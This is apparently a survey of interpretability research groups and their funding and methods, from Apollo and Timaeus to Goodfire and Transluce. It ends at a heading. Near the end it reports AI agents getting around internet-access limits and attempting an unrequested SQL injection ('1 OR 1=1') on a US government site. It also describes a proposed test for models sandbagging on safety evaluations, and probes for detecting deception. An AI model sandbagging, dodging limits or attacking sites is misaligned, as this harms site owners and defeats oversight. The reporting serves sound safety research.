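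The team tested how easy the pieces were to describe by showing an AI judge several passages that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. After the team filtered out very small importance values, the judge did about as well with the pieces as with the features of ordinary transcoders. VPD also needed fewer active parts than ordinary transcoders to reproduce the model equally well. This advantage disappeared when the team trained both methods on the same objective, although VPD still held up better when the test differed from the training.

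A stronger argument for VPD is that the number of pieces it used barely changed when the team gave it more or less capacity. They varied the capacity from half to four times the original, and VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces. A transcoder with room for more features tends to split broad features into narrower ones, so its number of features depends partly on the researchers' choice. Paulo and Belrose's experiments with different seeds had raised doubts about whether a network has any natural set of parts. VPD's stable count is encouraging, though it does not prove that two runs would find the same parts.

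VPD can also divide up attention, which has been difficult to do with transcoders and autoencoders. Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time. In this model, the team found a pair of pieces that directed attention to the previous token across several heads, although a single head had seemed to be responsible. Removing the interaction between the two pieces stopped all these heads from attending to recent tokens.

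To test practical use, the team edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked but also slightly changed other predictions. The team compared it with LoRA, a standard method that retrains a model by adding a small adjustment to its weights. With 947 examples, LoRA achieved the same effect and changed other predictions less. With only 10 examples, LoRA changed predictions on nearby text less than the hand edit did, but changed predictions on text in general more. The team acknowledged that it had chosen an unusually easy case, so hand editing remains a demonstration rather than a substitute for retraining.

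The search for damaging combinations revealed the most serious weakness. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, where 0 means no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, so some sets of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches may be the wrong goal, because a long enough search can exploit random noise in normally inactive parts of the network. They say they do not know how much resistance is enough, but they want much more than they have.

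In a forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about. That may be optimistic, since Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model in the study of false citations, has about 1,000 times as many weights as the model they split up. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied an earlier version of the method to a slightly larger model, GPT-2 Small, and found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball. But Bushnaq and colleagues say earlier work on GPT-2 covered only part of the model.

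### From Apollo to Goodfire

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) argued that most interpretability research followed the directions of the leading AI companies, and that an organization outside them should improve and criticize the methods. Apollo hoped to become that organization and was looking for a large funder. It had money from foundations, governments and AI companies, but on average only enough for nine months of spending. Its leaders spent much of their time raising money, and they described its salaries as uncompetitive.

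Lee Sharkey, a co-founder who led the interpretability team, left within months. Filan (2025) introduced him as a Goodfire researcher that June in episode *41* of an AI safety podcast. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, two more of the five researchers behind the first method, also moved to Goodfire. Another, Stefan Heimersheim, went to FAR.AI and later to Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile page. Goodfire had raised its Series A round in April 2025, so it could offer the team security that Apollo could not. The researchers may also have had other reasons to move.

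Apollo concentrated on its other work. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation because it expected demand for its services to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It announced a first investment round, led by the venture firm 50Y, and a plan to sell software that monitors AI agents as they write code (Apollo Research, 2026). *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) described research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own), the monitoring software and AI governance.

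One of the interpretability team's projects had been closer to this work. It used probes to detect deception by language models. Early results suggested that probes could serve as one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough to use alone.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus, which began with grants from Manifund's regrantors, studies how a network's structure forms during training, while most interpretability methods examine a finished network. Its approach comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many settings of the weights fit the data equally well.

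The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Take the lowest error that a model can reach, and let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings whose error is within ε of it. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

up to factors that involve the logarithm of ε. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there is a lot of room for the weights to change without doing much harm.

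Two toy models with weights x and y show the difference. In the first, the error is x² + y², which is lowest only where both weights are zero. The settings with an error of at most ε form a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.

If the error is x²y², it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The best settings form a cross instead of a point, and the settings with an error of at most ε form a band around it. Within a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the band's area is

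4√ε + 2√ε ln(1/ε)

Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks as √ε, so λ = 1/2.

| Error allowed (ε) | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |

When the allowed error falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by the same factor, but the band around the cross shrinks only by a factor of about 6. Both models have two weights, yet the second behaves like a simpler model. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of weights. A neural network's λ can be much lower, because many changes to its weights cancel out or have no effect.

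This matters for learning because a low λ can make up for a slightly worse fit. In Bayesian statistics, a learner considers all possible weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data better. With n examples, the total probability of the weights around a solution is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

where L is the solution's average error. The first factor favors accuracy and the second favors a low λ. Suppose a simple solution has a λ that is lower by 2 and an error that is higher by 0.01. Its advantage in simplicity is 2 ln n, and its disadvantage in accuracy is 0.01n. With 1,000 examples these are 13.8 and 10, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 examples they are 18.4 and 100, so the accurate one wins easily.

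A learner of this kind can therefore switch from a simple solution to a more complicated one as it sees more data. If something similar happens in neural networks, researchers could use changes in λ during training to detect when a new structure forms, even if they don't yet know what to look for.

The comparison with neural networks is inexact because a Bayesian learner considers all weight settings at once, whereas training follows a single path through them and may never reach the solution the theory favors. Researchers also cannot calculate λ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from settings close to the trained weights. Because λ is a single number, it might show that something changed during training, but researchers would need other tools to find out what the network had learned.

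### What a single agenda gains and risks

Parameter decomposition is an example of what a small group can gain by sticking to one idea. Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey worked on it through three versions, each fixing particular faults in the one before, and went from toy networks in January 2025 to a complete language model in April 2026. A team that had to produce something useful every few months might have given up after the toy networks, which had no practical value.

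A small group built around one idea can also pursue it after larger teams have lost interest. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer models. He cited research on Claude Sonnet in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods, and now prefers projects whose usefulness researchers can test on current models. If most teams make the same choice, work on full reverse engineering will depend on a few small groups. Each may be likely to fail, but it can still make sense for the field to support several with different approaches.

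A clear idea makes it easier for others to join. Christensen and Smith were independent researchers when they extended Apollo's method. The language model study included three people from MATS and another independent researcher, Linda Linsefors, who had a grant from Coefficient Giving. But a clear idea does not guarantee funding. Timaeus got early support from people who already knew its founders' work, while Apollo was still looking for a large interpretability funder after 18 months.

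A group built around one idea risks being wrong about it. Redwood spent more than a year on interpretability before its leaders decided they should have been doing something else. They might have taken much longer to decide this if the group had not built a strict test and believed the results. Many groups would find that difficult because their staff, reputation and funding depend on the idea they are testing. They have a reason to lower their aims when results disappoint and to describe meeting the lower aims as success. Greenblatt thinks this has happened across the field, where an early ambition was to turn entire models into code that people could understand.

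Redwood and Apollo both survived leaving interpretability, so they are only weak evidence that having a single agenda is dangerous for an organization. Redwood's leaders moved to AI control, and Coefficient later gave the group a large grant. Apollo already had a team that tested models for AI companies and governments. Timaeus would probably find such a change harder, because its researchers' expertise is in singular learning theory, a specialized area of mathematics that is less obviously useful elsewhere.

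Work on parameter decomposition began at Apollo and continued after Apollo changed direction, because Goodfire hired the people who understood it best. Its future now depends largely on whether Goodfire, a company with investors, still considers it worth funding.

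## Goodfire as a company, 2024 to 2026

Goodfire raised about $207 million in equity between August 2024 and February 2026, so it could afford to hire Apollo's researchers. Philanthropic grants that funders explicitly described as interpretability research total roughly $7.5 million over several years, barely more than Goodfire's first round.

### Founders and investors

Goodfire started in the spring or summer of 2024. Its founders include Eric Ho, the chief executive, and Tom McGrath, the chief scientist. McGrath had led a research team at Google DeepMind and co-written a paper on extracting new chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster. Other early staff left startups and nonprofits they had founded, or put academic careers on hold. According to Goodfire, they worked for months at South Park Commons, which also invested in the company. Goodfire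 was already a public benefit corporation when it announced its $7 million seed round in August 2024.

The venture firm Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and Anthropic among the other investors. Anthropic already had a large interpretability team. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

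In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million Series B round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Menlo, Lightspeed, Wing and South Park Commons invested again. Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. Goodfire did not name Anthropic as an investor this time, though its list ends with "others".

### From Ember to the model design environment

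Goodfire's first tools relied on sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes training "interpreter models" that translated the activations of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, into features that people could read and adjust. The company turned this approach into Ember, a platform that gave programmers direct access to a model's internals. In 2025 Goodfire presented Ember as a tool that would work with any model, though it had to train new sparse autoencoders for each model it wanted to support, because an autoencoder only works with the model whose activations it learned from.

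By February 2026 Goodfire was describing its product as a "model design environment". One part looks for flaws in what a model is learning during training, and another monitors the finished model in use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire also began having its own researchers work in the environment alongside the customer's staff, and said it would take on only a few "design partners". In May 2026 it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, the result of an outside audit of how a company protects customers' data. Large businesses often require this certification before they share sensitive data.

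Goodfire began to put more effort into intentional design. It argued that developers train models by feeding in data and watching the error fall, mostly without knowing what changes inside the model or why, and that a tool that only steers a finished model can't fix this. Its second main use for the environment was extracting scientific knowledge from specialized models.

The change probably had a commercial reason too. Open Philanthropy's staff had pointed out in 2025 that steering with autoencoder features could do no better than a well-written prompt, and a customer can write a prompt without paying Goodfire. A company that trains its own model has a problem that prompts don't solve, and usually a larger budget. But the change was gradual. Goodfire had already promised in 2025 that Ember would help people train models and discover knowledge hidden in them, and the Arc Institute was by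 then using Goodfire's tools on a DNA model.

### The case that neurons are already legible

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake, though he called this a working hypothesis rather than a settled result. He had helped create the view he was disputing. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing it there for later neurons to retrieve, and the circuit became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit like it.

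Another famous example was an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. He kept the same training data and model size but added newer techniques that help deep networks learn, and he reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, these changes shouldn't have fixed it, because the network had no more neurons than before.

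He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated things when they lack capacity, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing, but they weren't.

These experiments are good evidence that an image classifier doesn't need superposition to work well. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of photographs. "Easy to interpret" is also Cammarata's judgment of a network he had studied for years.

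He explains most of the remaining confusing neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches into new ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated roles. A chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so it is useful to follow a neuron through training and check whether the intermediate steps occurred.

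Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". By his preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started rated about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, even by its most lenient measure.

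Better tools, newer models and different criteria contribute to the gap between those figures. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One of his tools also counted some responses as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat".

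### The companion study of a language model

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on November 10. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The lead author, Curt Tigges, had worked on Neuronpedia at Decode Research. In a model of this type, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and g and u are lists of weights that the neuron learned. The function SiLU works roughly like a gate. It passes large positive values through almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can fire strongly in either direction. It then adds a × w to the model's running list of numbers, where w is fixed. A strong positive activation adds w and a strong negative one subtracts it, which is why Cammarata counted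 the two poles separately.

The researchers tested whether a model depends on only a few neurons at a time. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

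Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but a small increase in error can be equivalent to losing a lot of training. When error rose by about 5% in the much smaller language model that Goodfire had split into pieces in April, that model performed like one with only 27% of the training. The two models are too different to apply that figure directly, but weak activations probably still contribute somewhat to performance.

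The team next grouped each neuron's activations by what caused them and how later parts of the model used them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron had a main role involving Colorado and a rare second role involving tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The team tested the descriptions in several ways:

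- A second AI model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.
- An AI model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

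The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text usually has nothing to do with a neuron's subject. Distinguishing text about Colorado from text about Utah would be much harder. The newly written text is better evidence, since a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce record activations.

### Support from other researchers

Others were returning to neurons before Cammarata's essay appeared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used neurons instead of transcoder features to repeat one of the case studies from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and got similar results.

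In October, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reported that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. For these features, the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature would fire with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The match was closest when the feature was strong. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the corresponding neuron typically ranked about 12th when its feature was the strongest on a token, but only about 250th when the feature ranked 32nd. Researchers who train a transcoder may therefore be partly rediscovering neurons. Neurons also have the advantage of being the same for everyone who studies a model, whereas autoencoders trained with different random seeds can produce very different features.

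*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellowship program, and Dunlap is at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helped produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Because those subjects are unrelated, the neuron seems confusing if you look only at when it fires, but its effect is the same each time. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

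### Objections and replies

The nearly 26,000-word essay caused unusual excitement. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

Several interpretability researchers were much less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

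Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the work was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also said technical results on language models would follow. The November study partly answers the charge that he had only a hunch, but it doesn't resolve Hilton's objection, because a researcher could describe 90% of a model's neurons correctly and still understand very little of how they work together to produce an answer. Ryan Greenblatt had run into the same problem in much smaller models when he studied "is" and "was" at Redwood.

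The number of neurons involved strengthens Hilton's objection. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in error to 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons; in Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models grew faster than the share fell, so the number of neurons needed increased.

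| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If researchers could describe 97% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, about 8,600 of the 286,000 neurons the model needs for a single token would still be unexplained. Researchers would also have to work out how the other 277,000 interact. AI agents could perhaps do much of this, but a person could not read the resulting explanation.

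inneratom-ai also questioned the 7.8% figure from Goodfire's study. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If the researchers had ranked all the active neurons together, they would have needed to keep 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked tidy largely because the router sent them similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire studied, and is also planning a direct test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

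The results may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggested trying nonsense, malicious prompts and odd strings like "SolidGoldMagikarp". Safety researchers most need explanations for unusual situations like these. A description based on ordinary text may be accurate for text about the *Titanic* but miss what the same neuron does when someone is trying to make the model misbehave.

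### What the claim would change for Goodfire

If Cammarata is right, Goodfire can start studying a customer's model without first training autoencoders or transcoders for it. This would save computing power. It would matter most for intentional design, because a model changes throughout training and an autoencoder trained on an early version may not suit a later one, whereas researchers can follow the same neurons from start to finish.

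Early tests suggest that neurons would replace only some of the existing tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so a company selling monitors would probably still use trained classifiers. Comparing neurons before and after a model's final training helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, and this comparison could be a valuable service for customers who adapt someone else's model.

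The discovery would also weaken one of Goodfire's technical advantages. In 2025 Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* described Eric Ho as leading a team that had disentangled superposition. If there was little superposition to disentangle, that skill is less valuable, and anyone with a model's weights can look at its neurons. A commenter on Africa (2026), *David Africa's Shortform*, likewise noted that people could trace circuits without training transcoders first. Goodfire has already put an atlas of its neurons online. It would have to compete on the quality of its descriptions, its engineering and its access to models whose weights are secret.

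The neurons in these studies do not include a model's attention heads, which parameter decomposition can also split up. Goodfire would therefore have a reason to keep funding research on parameter decomposition even if Cammarata's account of neurons turned out to be correct.

### The talks with OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During this time, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information. The companies discussed either a partnership or a purchase of Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* (Seyfferth, 2026) covered the report on November 16.

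Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. He had considered buying the company behind the essay before he publicly praised it. His praise shows that a large developer took the idea seriously, but it is not independent support for the science.

A sale to OpenAI would have given Goodfire's investors a large profit and its researchers access to OpenAI's most capable models. But Goodfire could no longer have examined OpenAI as an outsider, and OpenAI's competitors might have stopped sharing their models with it. One of those competitors, Anthropic, was a Goodfire investor. Because Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, its directors could have weighed the effect on its public purpose against the price. On the day the news came out, OpenAI announced its embedded assessments,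 a more limited arrangement that includes Goodfire.

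## Transluce: from describing neurons to investigating agents, 2024 to 2026

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in October 2024. Its first releases that year included descriptions of every neuron in one of Meta's Llama models. Steinhardt, the chief executive, runs an AI safety group at UC Berkeley and helped design MMLU, a common test of language models, according to Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, is a research scientist at MIT with a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*.

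### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

In the letter introducing Transluce, the founders argued that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own models' safety because their commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. Outsiders would need tools good enough to check the companies' conclusions, and the founders wanted these tools to be scalable and open.

"Scalable" meant training AI agents to study models and explain the results, because people can't read all of a model's activations, training data or possible answers. "Open" meant publishing the tools, letting outside evaluators use them and improving them in response to criticism. Transluce planned to start with models whose weights anyone can download, so that others could check its analyses, and later take the tools to AI developers and governments.

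Transluce is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could profit from a favorable finding. It still needs income, however, and has an independence policy to limit the influence of the organizations it deals with. According to Transluce's *Governance*, it also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work.

One reader of the letter objected that if a test is public, developers will adjust their models to pass it. If Transluce ran the test for them instead, it would at least know how many times each developer had tried. But outsiders would then have to trust Transluce's results, and the founders wanted to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

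### A description for every neuron

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than people, as OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledged. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method by training models specifically for the job. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

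1. Search a large collection of chats and web pages for the excerpts on which a neuron fires most strongly. Each neuron gets separate excerpts for its positive and negative directions.
2. Show 10 to 20 of the excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, to an "explainer" model, which writes 25 possible descriptions.
3. Give each description to a second model, the "simulator", along with new excerpts. The simulator predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token, from 0 to 10.
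4. Keep the description that leads to the best predictions.

The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[ Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² ]

Here i runs over the tokens, and p̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are no help. For one neuron, a description about technical information scored 0.01, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

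To train the explainer, the team had an ordinary copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They then trained the model to write the best-scoring description on its first attempt. Without this training, the model would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the trained version's results with 50.

The team compared the explainer's descriptions of 100 random neurons with a person's. One of the researchers, who had scored highest of the four people who tried the task, wrote the human descriptions.

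| Simulator | Average score, explainer | Average score, human | Explainer scored higher on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by the team | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 neurons |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not specially trained | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 neurons |

The second simulator is a useful check because the first was trained on machine-written descriptions and might have favored their style. The explainer's descriptions still scored higher, but it had 25 attempts per neuron, while the person made about three and could revise them after seeing the scores. The results therefore show that the whole procedure matches a careful person, but not that the explainer itself describes neurons better.

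Cost is a much clearer advantage. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The person needed 3.6 minutes to describe one direction of one neuron, so describing one direction of every neuron would take them about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

A description can also score well even if it is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "stop", a simulator can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. Choi and colleagues added five random excerpts to each test to penalize broad descriptions, but random text rarely contains a "stop" without a "don't". They also warned that their descriptions mostly cover a neuron's strongest activations and don't explain how the model uses them.

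### Tracing a wrong answer with Monitor

Monitor is an interface that lets people use these descriptions to investigate a model's answer. A user chats with Llama and sees which neurons influenced the reply. An AI assistant groups neurons with related descriptions, and the user can strengthen or suppress a whole group.

A reader of the founders' letter tried it on a spelling mistake:

- The reader asked how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and Llama answered zero.
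- Monitor showed groups of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities. The reader's interpretation was that Llama had connected "rs" with Rs, the abbreviation for rupees.
- The reader suppressed those neurons and asked again. Llama correctly answered two.

The experiment found a plausible cause that people would be unlikely to guess from the wrong answer, and tested it by changing the network. But it used a single question with only a few plausible answers, so many other changes might have turned "zero" into "two". A stronger test would suppress the same number of unrelated neurons and try several other words. Rewording the question to ask about "the letter r" would also test the rupee explanation, without access to the neurons.

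### Docent and the agents' transcripts

Transluce studied model behavior from the beginning. Its first releases included "investigator agents", which search for prompts that make another model behave in a particular way. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce later developed a way to calculate a lower bound on how often a rare behavior occurs. Such a bound can show that a model has a problem but cannot rule one out.

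An agent may issue hundreds of commands during one task, and the record of its messages, commands and results (its transcript) can be too long for anyone to read. Transluce's tool Docent analyzes many transcripts at once, without using activations. A user describes a behavior in ordinary words, and Docent turns the description into specific criteria that an AI model can apply to every transcript, according to Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025).

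Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a typical use of Docent. Terminal-Bench tests how well agents do complex tasks by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower on it than the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce ran the test again, found an 11.4-point gap, and had Docent compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks.

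Docent found a probable cause in under an hour. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, often while installing large packages or training a model, compared with 29% for the older model. The instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex did better by 7 points. That comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, so it doesn't prove the newer model is better overall, but it suggests the original scores were misleading. The fault came largely from how the test was set up, so the model's activations would have been a poor place to look for it.

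### Models that answer questions about other models

A Docent user must already have transcripts and some idea of what to look for. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposed a more general assistant that would learn about one "subject model" from the results of a huge number of experiments on it. Someone could then ask the assistant when the subject model "sandbags", or deliberately performs below its ability.

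The assistant would first turn the question into a short computer program:

1. Generate 20 tasks of one kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. Run the subject model on each task twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation.
3. Have another AI model rate the skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
4. Print whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.
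5. Print the kind of task.

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. The program prints the kind of task last, so an assistant that learns to predict its output must work backward from the drop in quality to the tasks likely to cause it. This is Bayesian inference:

P(task | drop) ∝ P(drop | task) × P(task)

Suppose 10% of the experiments use coding tasks and 90% use summaries, and quality drops in 40% of the coding experiments and 2% of the summary experiments. Given that quality dropped, the assistant should assign a probability of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.018), or 69%, to the task having been coding. If half the experiments had used coding tasks, the probability would be 95%, even though the subject model would be the same. Steinhardt acknowledges that an unnatural choice of inputs could lead to poor conclusions.

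Transluce hopes to create about 100,000 programs and run each on about 10,000 inputs. An AI model would create most of the programs by adapting experiments from some 10,000 published papers. The runs would produce about a billion records, containing about a trillion tokens. The assistant would first learn to predict these records, then practice on harder problems with checkable answers, and then learn to answer questions in ordinary language. A person could verify any answer by running the program behind it.

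Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because it records what the programs returned. The recorded outputs are correct, but they may still be misleading, since the AI judge might rate answers badly, or the safety label might confuse the subject model without making it sandbag. A reader of *Oversight Assistants*, an earlier version of the agenda from January 2026, raised the related difficulty that some misbehavior is hard to verify at all, such as cheating on a coding task well enough to fool expert programmers.

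The neuron explainer is an early, narrow example of the idea, and Transluce's *Research* page now lists it under the same heading. It explains only what makes a given neuron fire, and its training data came from experiments that a computer could score. Its success is encouraging, but a description of a neuron is much easier to check than a claim about a hidden goal. Later work under this heading includes attempts to predict the effects of finetuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and to build larger "activation oracles", models that answer questions about another model's activations.

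### Agents on public websites

In September 2026 Transluce began publishing investigations of AI agents that had acted on real websites. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) analyzed tens of thousands of queries that agents had apparently sent through a service for scanning web addresses. The agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access. In one case from March 6, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly and then tried a service that converts web pages to text. When both failed, it packed a small program into a web address.

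A week later, the team reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) that agents had made more than 200,000 requests on June 17 to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. The agents were apparently looking up school statistics. They sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, which kept copies.

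The site's web addresses contain a number for each state. For about 40 seconds, the agents tried unusual values such as 0, −1 and 999. They then entered "1 OR 1=1", a simple form of SQL injection, which tries to make a database run a visitor's text as part of a command. Because 1 always equals 1, a vulnerable site might have returned the records for every state. The attempt failed, and the department said it had seen no effect on its services.

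The team used the same records to work out what the agents were doing. Nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to students bullied over race in 2017–2018. They included the site's codes for that school year, that type of bullying and those four states.

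More than 10,000 requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI. The tag is weak evidence by itself because anyone could have added it. But OpenAI disclosed that month that its models may have targeted government websites, and *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) listed the department among the targets. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that the activity happened during testing.

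Of 899 similar requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 contained attacks, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Volunteers have since contributed further cases to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, some from agents whose model and operator nobody has identified.

### What remains for internal methods

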